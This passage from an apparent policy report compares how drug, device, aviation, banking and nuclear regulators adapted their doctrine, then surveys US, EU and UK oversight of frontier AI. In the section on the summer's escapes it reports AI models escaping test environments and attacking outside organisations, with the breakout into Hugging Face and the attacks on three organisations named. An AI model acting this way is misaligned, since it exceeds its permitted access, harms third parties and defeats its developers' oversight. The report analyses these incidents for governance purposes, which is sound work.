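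Change plans are close to untested. Even if makers had released 100 updates under their plans and none had caused harm, the true rate of harmful updates could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule used earlier for flight hours. That is not far below the share of AI devices that makers have recalled. Problems have also had little time to appear. Of the 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 were cleared in 2025, and any updates to them are more recent still. Among recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the median time to recall was 15 months.

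More time will help only if the data are good, and most of the data come from the firms. The device maker runs the tests, investigates complaints and usually decides on a recall. An honest maker that looks hard for faults will report more of them than a careless one, so a low count of recalls or findings can mean either good products or poor monitoring. Unlike the other industries, banks already retrain models without asking anyone, so the arrangements for them have had plenty of use, but few of the results are visible.

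The two disasters with ordinary software are more informative than AI's uneventful record. Boeing and JPMorgan each had their own employees judge an important change, and a change plan also relies on company staff. A plan would have helped with Boeing's modification, because a movement of 2.5 degrees would have exceeded an authorised limit of 0.6. It would have helped much less with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, because the error was in the measurement itself. A maker with the same kind of error in its test software would see its update pass, file the result in its own records and release the new version.

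## Why did the agencies add to their rules and not rewrite them?

Applied to the four sectors, the four-part test gives these answers as of December 2026.

| | (a) What the agency approves | (b) Evidence | (c) Burden of proof | (d) Changes needing fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (FDA) | Same | Same test, but draft advice also asks for evidence about the model | Same | Same |
| Medical devices (FDA) | Still a device, now sometimes with a plan for changing it | Same standard, but the FDA doesn't see later results before release | Lighter for the maker after authorisation | Changed by statute in 2022 |
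| Aircraft (EASA, FAA) | Same | Would change under EASA's proposals | Same | Same |
| Banks (US agencies) | No general approval of models, before or now | Less since April 2026 | Heavier for two of the agencies since August 2026 | None, before or now |

Only the device rule on changes is both in force and resulted from efforts to regulate learning software. American bank supervisors made many changes in 2026, but mainly to demand less of banks in general.

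The claim that doctrine has stayed the same is weakest for devices. A hospital may be running version 5 of the X-ray classifier when the FDA has reviewed only version 1 and the change plan. It is fair to say that the FDA approved a process that produced version 1 as its first output, and that treating the plan as a feature of the device only makes this look like product approval.

Approval of a device with a change plan is better understood as approval of a process, though few devices have such a plan so far. The usual objection is that regulators have always examined processes along with products. A drug application describes how the company will make the drug, and most of DO-178C concerns how engineers write software. But a drug factory's process is meant to produce the same pill every time, while a classifier's maker files a plan so that it can sell a different version later.

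In the opening chapter of a book on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complained that scholars tended to treat every change as a minor adjustment that kept the existing system going. The four-part test could mislead in the same way, because it compares two dates and gives little weight to a series of small additions that all point in the same direction.

### How path dependence works

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses "path dependence" to mean a process with increasing returns. Each step along a path makes it harder to switch to an alternative, so another step in the same direction becomes more likely. People often use the term more broadly, to mean only that history matters.

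His illustration is an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first three draws are all red, which happens one time in four, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and black has only about a 1 in 16 chance of ending up in the majority. Three red draws at the end would barely change the proportions.

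Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four have counterparts in regulation. The first is set-up costs. A company that has bought tools and trained engineers to produce DO-178C evidence would have to spend that money again under a different standard. The second is learning through practice. FDA reviewers have practiced comparing AI devices with earlier ones, and have cleared more than 1,000 this way. The third is coordination, which makes a choice more useful when others make it too. Because the FAA and EASA accept the same software standard, a manufacturer can prepare one body of evidence for both. The fourth is that people adapt to what they expect others to do. Aviation companies are waiting for the joint standard on machine learning because they expect the authorities to accept it, and their waiting makes acceptance more likely.

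The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets usually correct bad paths, because investors can profit by backing a better product early. Pierson answers that this correction works poorly for political institutions. Investors can't buy a stake in a better way of approving devices, and no rival agency competes for the FDA's applicants. People also struggle to learn from mistakes when they can't easily tell how well a policy is working. This is true of change plans, because device makers don't publish how their updates performed.

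Increasing returns explain why institutions persist. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen (2010) distinguish four modes by which institutions still change. They expect the mode to depend on whether defenders of the old rules can block a change and how much discretion officials have in applying those rules.

| Mode | What happens | When to expect it | A regulatory example |
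|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules go on top of or beside the old ones | Defenders can block change, officials have little discretion | Congress added change plans to the existing routes for devices |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world does | Defenders can block change, officials have much discretion | Patients take their symptoms to general chatbots, which device law may not cover |
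| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people use them for new ends | Defenders are weak, officials have much discretion | Two bank agencies redefined "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase Congress left undefined |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old | Defenders are weak, officials have little discretion | Three bank agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models |

Device law has stayed the same, but it now covers a smaller share of the medical advice people get from software. Drift here means this change in the law's reach, not a model losing accuracy.

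The theory fits three of the examples fairly well and the fourth badly. The 2011 guidance left banks and examiners plenty of discretion, so Mahoney and Thelen's scheme would predict that the agencies would reinterpret it, not discard it. Béland and Powell, discussing social policy, repeat a wider complaint that these labels often describe a change without explaining it. Calling change plans "layering" does not explain why Congress added a section to device law instead of rewriting the law.

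### Six other explanations

If path dependence played a part, we would expect an agency to keep its old test even where the law allows a different one that officials would prefer. We would also expect the test to be harder to replace the more companies and staff have invested in it. Other explanations lead to different predictions.

Statutes may forbid agencies to do more than add to their rules. If so, we would expect agencies to go as far as the law allows and to act soon after a legislature changes it. The device record partly fits this explanation. The FDA published its detailed advice on change plans only after Congress had authorised them, but it had accepted the first plans in 2020, so the law was less restrictive than it seemed. EASA can issue its own specifications but has to wait for the European Commission before it can change the aviation regulations.

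Formal rulemaking is slow, which could lead agencies to prefer guidance even where a binding rule would work better. If so, tests that rest on guidance should change most, and that is roughly what happened with bank models. But the OCC and the FDIC completed a formal rule in August 2026 when they wanted one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had more than 25 rulemakings under way in July after a presidential order to review all its rules, according to the think-tank report *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The slowness of rulemaking seems to stop agencies mainly when nobody powerful is pushing for change. Guidance can be slow too, as the FDA's advice on AI in drug submissions has been a draft for nearly two years.

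If international harmonisation explains the agencies' choices, agencies should move together when the products they regulate cross borders and separately when they don't. Aircraft cross borders, and the FAA and EASA are waiting for the same standard. Banks' internal models mostly stay within one country, and American supervisors relaxed their expectations while Canada's tightened theirs. Devices fit this pattern less well, because Congress authorised change plans more than three years before the international forum published its version.

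The evidence that industry pressure explains this pattern is mixed. If it did, agencies would be expected to keep the parts of a doctrine that established firms like and drop the rest. The device lobby did say that the FDA already had enough power over generative AI. But the FDA turned down a company's petition to exempt radiology software from review, and companies disagree with one another. A firm with many cleared devices benefits from a system of predicates, which a newcomer may find a burden.

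Deregulatory politics in Washington explains the direction of some recent changes better than it explains why agencies keep old tests. Changes driven by such politics should begin in 2025, reduce the burden on companies, and reach practices that have nothing to do with AI. The American bank rules match on all three points. But the wider pattern is older, since the FDA sketched its change plans in 2019 and Congress authorised them in 2022, and regulators in Canada, Singapore and the EU have been adding requirements.

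The last possibility is that the old tests still fit. If so, officials who had the chance to start afresh would choose much the same tests and say so. This is persuasive for drugs, because whether a cancer drug prolongs life doesn't depend on whether a person or a model picked the trial's participants, provided the trial is sound. For device software, however, the FDA tried an alternative and then said that the old tests did not fit.

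### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA tried an alternative, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program, from 2017 to 2022. Under Pre-Cert, it would have appraised the company that makes the software, then relied on that appraisal when reviewing the company's products. The pilot is the best available test of these explanations because the agency was trying to change what it approves. RAPS reported that industry praised the idea, and quoted FDA official Brendan O'Leary, who wanted to replace "an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous".

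The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes a design in which a company would go through an "excellence appraisal" of how it develops, tests, secures and maintains its software. If the company did well, its devices would get a streamlined review, and some low-risk ones might need no review at all. The company would then monitor how its products performed in use. For the maker of the X-ray classifier, the FDA would have closely examined how the company controls retraining and handles complaints, and spent less time on the classifier.

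The FDA chose nine companies, which RAPS listed as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It chose fewer than ten because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more parties. FDA staff visited each company for two days and gradually assembled a list of 250 performance measures, sorted into categories such as complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks" (withdrawals of a faulty release).

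FDA staff tested the approach in two ways. First, they took submissions the agency had already reviewed and replaced some of the software documents with a summary of an appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a full report, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

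Second, they ran the new approach alongside the old one. Volunteers submitted real devices through the De Novo route, and the FDA compared its ordinary review with a mock package built from the appraisal and a streamlined review. The FDA always used the ordinary review to decide whether a device could go on sale.

The worst of the pilot's several legal obstacles came from the De Novo route. When the FDA authorises a new type of device this way, it writes "special controls" for that type, which bind every later device that claims equivalence to the first. If the controls for one participant's device had included an appraisal of the company, they would also have applied to competitors outside the pilot. So the FDA could not try the scheme on many devices, or confine its effects to the few it had. It also had no power to demand more data than existing law required. The companies volunteered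 a good deal of data, but in such different forms that staff struggled to develop a repeatable method from it.

Other problems had nothing to do with the law. The FDA had deliberately left the early appraisals without fixed criteria, and their results turned out too vague to support a decision. Staff also concluded that an appraisal could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company with excellent engineers and a quick complaints desk can still release a classifier that misses small collapsed lungs, and finding out requires testing it on films. Another weakness of approving companies, which the pilot did not get far enough to encounter, is that products can change owners. Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt seven months after the final report and sold its products to other firms. An appraisal of the seller's culture would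 not apply to the new owners, although a product's authorisation can remain valid after such a sale.

The FDA concluded in September 2022 that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation. Its 2020 progress update had already listed statutory authority among the matters to work out.

Industry preference explains this case poorly, because companies liked the scheme and did not get it. The statute explains it best, although that account comes from the FDA, and an agency closing a pilot may find it easier to blame the law than the idea. The vague appraisals and the need for clinical tests support the view that the old test fits, at least for deciding whether a device works. Officials disliked the device classes and slow procedures around that test, but they still wanted clinical results.

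The De Novo problem shows path dependence. Under the device law, one authorisation becomes the starting point for others, so the FDA could not treat one company differently without affecting its competitors. The agency's request also shows path dependence, because it suggested that new authority could be "supplemental to, and not replace" the established routes, which would have added another layer. Three months later, Congress changed the device law in a year-end spending package. It authorised change plans for individual products but not company appraisals. Limits in the statute therefore explain why the FDA stopped, but not why Congress, which could have removed them, chose the smaller change.

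No single explanation covers all four sectors. Device regulators added to their rules mainly because of their statute, and drug regulators mainly because their existing rules already fit learning systems well. Aviation authorities rely on shared standards and have no agreed way to prove that a trained model is safe enough, and both hold them back. In American banking, deregulatory politics mattered more than any feature of learning systems. Path dependence is plausible in every sector but hard to isolate, because in each one another explanation would account for the same result.

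### When Congress did rewrite the test

Congress has thoroughly rewritten FDA doctrine at least twice since 1938, for drugs in 1962 and for devices in 1976. Both times, people had been hurt and somebody had already worked out what to do.

Under the 1938 drug act, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Its application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly about prices, and later proposed a bill that also required proof of effectiveness. By the summer of 1962 his opponents had weakened it badly. Then newspapers reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to let thalidomide onto the American market. Doctors abroad had prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of their children had been born with severe deformities. Congress passed a strengthened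 bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

The new law changed the evidence (b) by requiring "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. It also changed the burden of proof (c), because a drug now needed the FDA's approval and no longer went on sale by default. The effectiveness test was not needed to stop thalidomide, because the drug was dangerous and Kelsey had blocked it under the old law. The disaster led Congress to pass the new law, but Kefauver's staff had already worked out most of its content.

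Changing the test also took a lot of work. The FDA had to review more than 3,000 products that it had let onto the market since 1938. It found about 1,000 of them ineffective and was still finishing the review in the 1980s. An agency that replaced its test for AI devices would similarly have to decide whether to review the ones it has already authorised.

Before 1976 the FDA could generally act against a dangerous device only once it was on sale. To gain more control, officials sometimes regulated devices as drugs, and in 1969 the Supreme Court let them do so with a paper disc that laboratories used to choose antibiotics. Mahoney and Thelen call this conversion, the use of an old law for a new purpose. In 1970 a government committee under the cardiologist Theodore Cooper reported that the previous decade's medical literature described about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal,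 and proposed sorting devices by risk. Congress did not pass a device law until 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had caused infections and deaths among its users.

The 1976 law established the three classes of device that the FDA still uses, with premarket approval for the riskiest. This was a change to (a), since most devices had not needed approval before. But even this rewrite generally let devices already on sale stay on the market, and manufacturers could sell new ones by showing that they were substantially equivalent to those. This became the 510(k) route, which most AI devices today have taken through chains of comparison to earlier devices.

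Disasters do not always lead to a new test for approval. After Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, Congress gave the FDA power to demand further studies of drugs already on sale but did not change the test for approving them. The 2020 aviation law, passed after the 737 MAX crashes, also kept the basic test for approving a design. Two rewrites are too few to support a firm rule, but Congress needed no disaster to authorise change plans, which only added to the existing rules.

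### A new agency with an old doctrine

A country might escape an old doctrine by setting up a new agency. The United States tried this with nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had two conflicting jobs, encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. In 1956 its chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking for a new type of reactor near Detroit, although the AEC had not finished the review needed to authorise construction. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the AEC then issued the permit even though its advisory committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely.

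By the early 1970s, one critic was comparing the arrangement to "letting the fox guard the henhouse", according to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted a split, and President Nixon hoped a new agency would license plants faster. According to a U.S. Senate committee report, the bill was meant to pull together scattered energy research and "upgrade" the regulation of nuclear power. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975 with safety as its only job.

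The NRC inherited nearly everything else. By law, it received "all the licensing and related regulatory functions" of the AEC, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still governed them. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* notes that four of the first five commissioners had worked with or for the AEC. On the day the agency opened, the answers to all four questions were the same as the day before. The main gain was independence, since people responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule the regulators on safety.

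Four years later, an accident changed how the NRC worked far more than the reorganisation had. A stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted about half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission on the accident criticised the NRC for concentrating on licences at the expense of safety, and found that some of the "old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in important offices. The NRC then tightened the training and testing of operators and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It also set up an office to study operating data, because similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere and nobody had put the reports together. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

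The NRC describes what it inherited as a "mixed legacy" that included twenty years of conscientious regulation. Without its inherited engineers, the new agency would have had trouble judging a reactor at all. *Atomic Fission*, a history by the two agencies' own historians (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), ends in the early 1980s, when the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it.

Some of the AEC's choices lasted even longer. Most American reactors use ordinary water as coolant, and Pierson lists that design's success as a standard example of increasing returns in technology. The licensing rules developed around those reactors, so a company with a different design had to fit it into requirements written for water-cooled ones or ask for exemptions. The NRC began work on a technology-neutral route for advanced reactors only after Congress told it to in 2019, 44 years after the agency opened.

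## Which existing bodies now oversee frontier AI, and with what powers?

The United States, the European Union and Britain have given oversight of frontier AI to existing bodies, or to small offices inside them, rather than creating a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the US, these include an intelligence agency, a standards institute, New York's financial regulator and California's emergency services office.

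These bodies mostly oversee models, whereas the agencies in earlier sections oversee uses. The FDA reviews a medical assistant but not the frontier model underneath it, and the OCC's examiners look at what a bank does with a system. Oversight of models applies regardless of who uses them, and sometimes covers what happens before anyone outside the developer has used them.

| Body | Parent institution | What it oversees | Binding power over developers | Sanctions |
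|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency, with the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency | US federal departments | Models with advanced hacking ability | None | None |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Models that developers submit | None | None |
| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Large developers' disclosures and incident reports | Can write and enforce rules | Fines |
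| California's Office of Emergency Services | Governor's office | Incident reports and risk summaries | Developers must report to it | Fines, through the attorney general |
| AI Office | European Commission | General-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models | Fines, removal from the market |
| AI Security Institute | UK science and technology department | Models that developers submit | None | None |

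None of them has to approve a model before its developer releases it.

### Thirty days for the National Security Agency

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to write a classified test of how well AI models can hack. It also required them to design a voluntary scheme for developers to share models early. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

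A developer in the scheme can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public. The developer can work with officials to choose these partners. If a developer planned to give the model to power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government's access could start as early as 30 January.

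The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, and one that joins faces no penalty for releasing a model early. The test covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert advice on growing a dangerous virus would fall outside the scheme.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the scheme, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found it still unpublished. Developers could train their models on the test questions if these were public, but that is no reason to withhold the rest of the document, which would tell outsiders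 what participating companies have agreed to do.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if large developers do not participate, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. Funding is also uncertain because the order relies on existing budgets.

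According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also acted outside this scheme when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The Service does not name the legal power used. The suspension may make it harder for developers to treat a request for early access as optional. A published power would protect them better, because they could read it beforehand and challenge it in court.

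Federal criminal law binds everyone, and Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main computer crime statute generally applies to people who gain access intentionally, so it fits a hacker who sends out an agent better than a developer whose agent escapes from a test.

### The Commerce Department's centre

The federal body with the most published experience of testing frontier models is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.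 Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

The centre works by agreement and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". The June order gave NIST, which had done the testing, only a consulting role, advising the NSA on the new scheme.

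The independence of the US centre for AI safety is now in doubt. The Associated Press wrote in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). It added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). When testing is voluntary, the tester has little to work with besides access and credibility. If the centre publishes nothing, a developer can say that the government has tested its model, and nobody outside can check what the testers found.

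### A new name and no new powers

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name follows Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A bank's loan model therefore counts as SI. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording.

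The order could matter more later. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress. A definition limited to the most capable models could give Congress a category to regulate, but one that simply replaced "AI" would change nothing.

Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a document alongside the president, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the document as an accord separate from the executive order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead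 of regulating them.

Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells the public that it tests every model in a certain way, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general may be able to sue it for deceiving consumers. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

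### Proposals in Congress

Congress could make voluntary testing mandatory. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), which would require evaluation of certain models before release. It also cites a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.

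In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

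Anthropic's test would put the burden of proof on the government, as in bank supervision. That burden would be hard to meet for a model that nobody has used yet, because the developer would hold most of the evidence. But a court could act within days, and there is currently no such federal procedure.

Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to step up its oversight of AI after the Democrats' gains in November. Hearings and subpoenas can force companies to disclose information, but they can't set a safety standard.

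### New York chose its financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the office's powers extend to large AI developers in any industry. State officials presented the choice of department as building on its existing work, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025).

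New York's Department of Financial Services has some experience relevant to overseeing frontier AI. It has licensed cryptocurrency companies since 2015, and its cybersecurity rules require financial firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the act's final text was available, gives the same deadline for AI safety incidents. The department is therefore used to receiving urgent reports from reluctant companies, but it has much less experience judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

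Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes developers giving their safety documents to the state's homeland security and emergency services division and to the attorney general. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, incident reports go to the Department of Financial Services in the final version. An office in the department enforces some of the duties, and the attorney general enforces others. The office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own.

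Hochul objected that the bill lawmakers first passed imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, so the office's power to write rules probably matters more.

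### California chose its emergency services office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it sets no particular standard for these frameworks. A developer must say whether and how it assesses the risks, so a weak but honest framework could satisfy the law.

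Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which usually coordinates the state's response to disasters. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Anyone filing a report must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default schedule is every three months, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. These summaries are unusual because product regulators seldom learn how a company uses a product before selling it.

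The office has no power to order a developer to change a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or publish what the law requires, for up to $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what will follow from the reports, which the public may never see. Some information should emerge soon, since the office must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

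The federal government could displace both states' laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so both states' laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

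### Would the states have heard about the summer's escapes?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 test these reporting duties. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance publisher's summary, lists several kinds of safety incident, and the escapes fit them poorly. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, but neither escape caused anything close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Another is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

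A third kind comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation of their hacking skills. That evaluation was presumably not meant to test whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception, and OpenAI could argue that the catastrophic risk had not increased.

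California's definitions are much the same, so it is unclear whether its emergency services office could have required a report on either escape. New York's law was not yet in force. The public learned about both escapes because the companies disclosed them. New York's new office could clarify the reporting duty by rule, as far as the statute's definition allows.

### The European Commission's AI Office

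The European Union has the strongest binding powers over models. Under its AI Act, makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, such as documenting how they trained them. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

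The European Commission oversees frontier AI through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, or ordering the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times New York's maximum for a violation.

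Developers can sell a model in Europe without prior approval from the AI Office. This resembles bank supervision more than device clearance, though the Commission can take a model off the market more directly than a bank examiner can remove a bank's product.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The summer's escapes have become the first test of these powers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

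On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the two escapes, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Both happened during testing, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

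The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent loose on the internet is in the real world, but its escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The exemption and Article 55 are easiest to reconcile if that duty starts once a model is on the market and then covers its further development. In that case, much depends on whether the company was already selling the model that escaped, or an earlier version of it.

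Timing may also be a problem. OpenAI's models broke out in July, when the company already had duties under the act but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for breaches before 2 August. The Commission might reply that a flawed risk assessment remained flawed after that date. If the companies won on the exemption, the AI Office could still act on a released model, but it would have little authority over the laboratory, where both escapes began.

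### Aircraft have their own route

The AI Act treats AI in regulated products separately from general-purpose models. For medical devices, its requirements for high-risk systems apply alongside device law. Most of the act does not apply directly to products in aviation, cars and a few other sectors. For aviation, Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules about AI in safety components. These requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

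EASA's 2025 proposal on trained models would apply these requirements to aviation, but it does not yet bind aircraft makers. EASA still uses its own test to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and the AI Office has no say in that decision.

If a company built a cockpit assistant on a general-purpose model, the AI Office would oversee the model's developer, and EASA would decide whether the assistant could go into a certified aircraft. If the developer updated the model, the AI Office would look for new systemic risks, and EASA would check whether the assistant still met its requirements. The two might not learn of each other's findings unless they arranged to share them.

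### Britain relies on sector regulators

Britain has no general AI statute. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, without giving them new powers. The medicines regulator therefore deals with AI in devices, the Civil Aviation Authority with AI in aircraft, and the Prudential Regulation Authority with banks' models. Each has binding powers, but only in its own sector. The communications regulator, Ofcom, comes closest to overseeing general chatbots. Its online safety powers cover some of them, depending on how the service works, and it can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

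The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more staff and a longer public record than many regulators' AI teams. However, it has no regulatory powers, so it depends on developers for access to their models, and they can ignore its advice.

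In 2024 the British government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it seems not to have done so by December 2026. If the AI Security Institute found a serious danger in a model the day before its release, it could warn the developer and tell ministers. Sector regulators could act only once somebody used the model in their field.

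## What does this record predict for frontier AI overseen by an existing agency?

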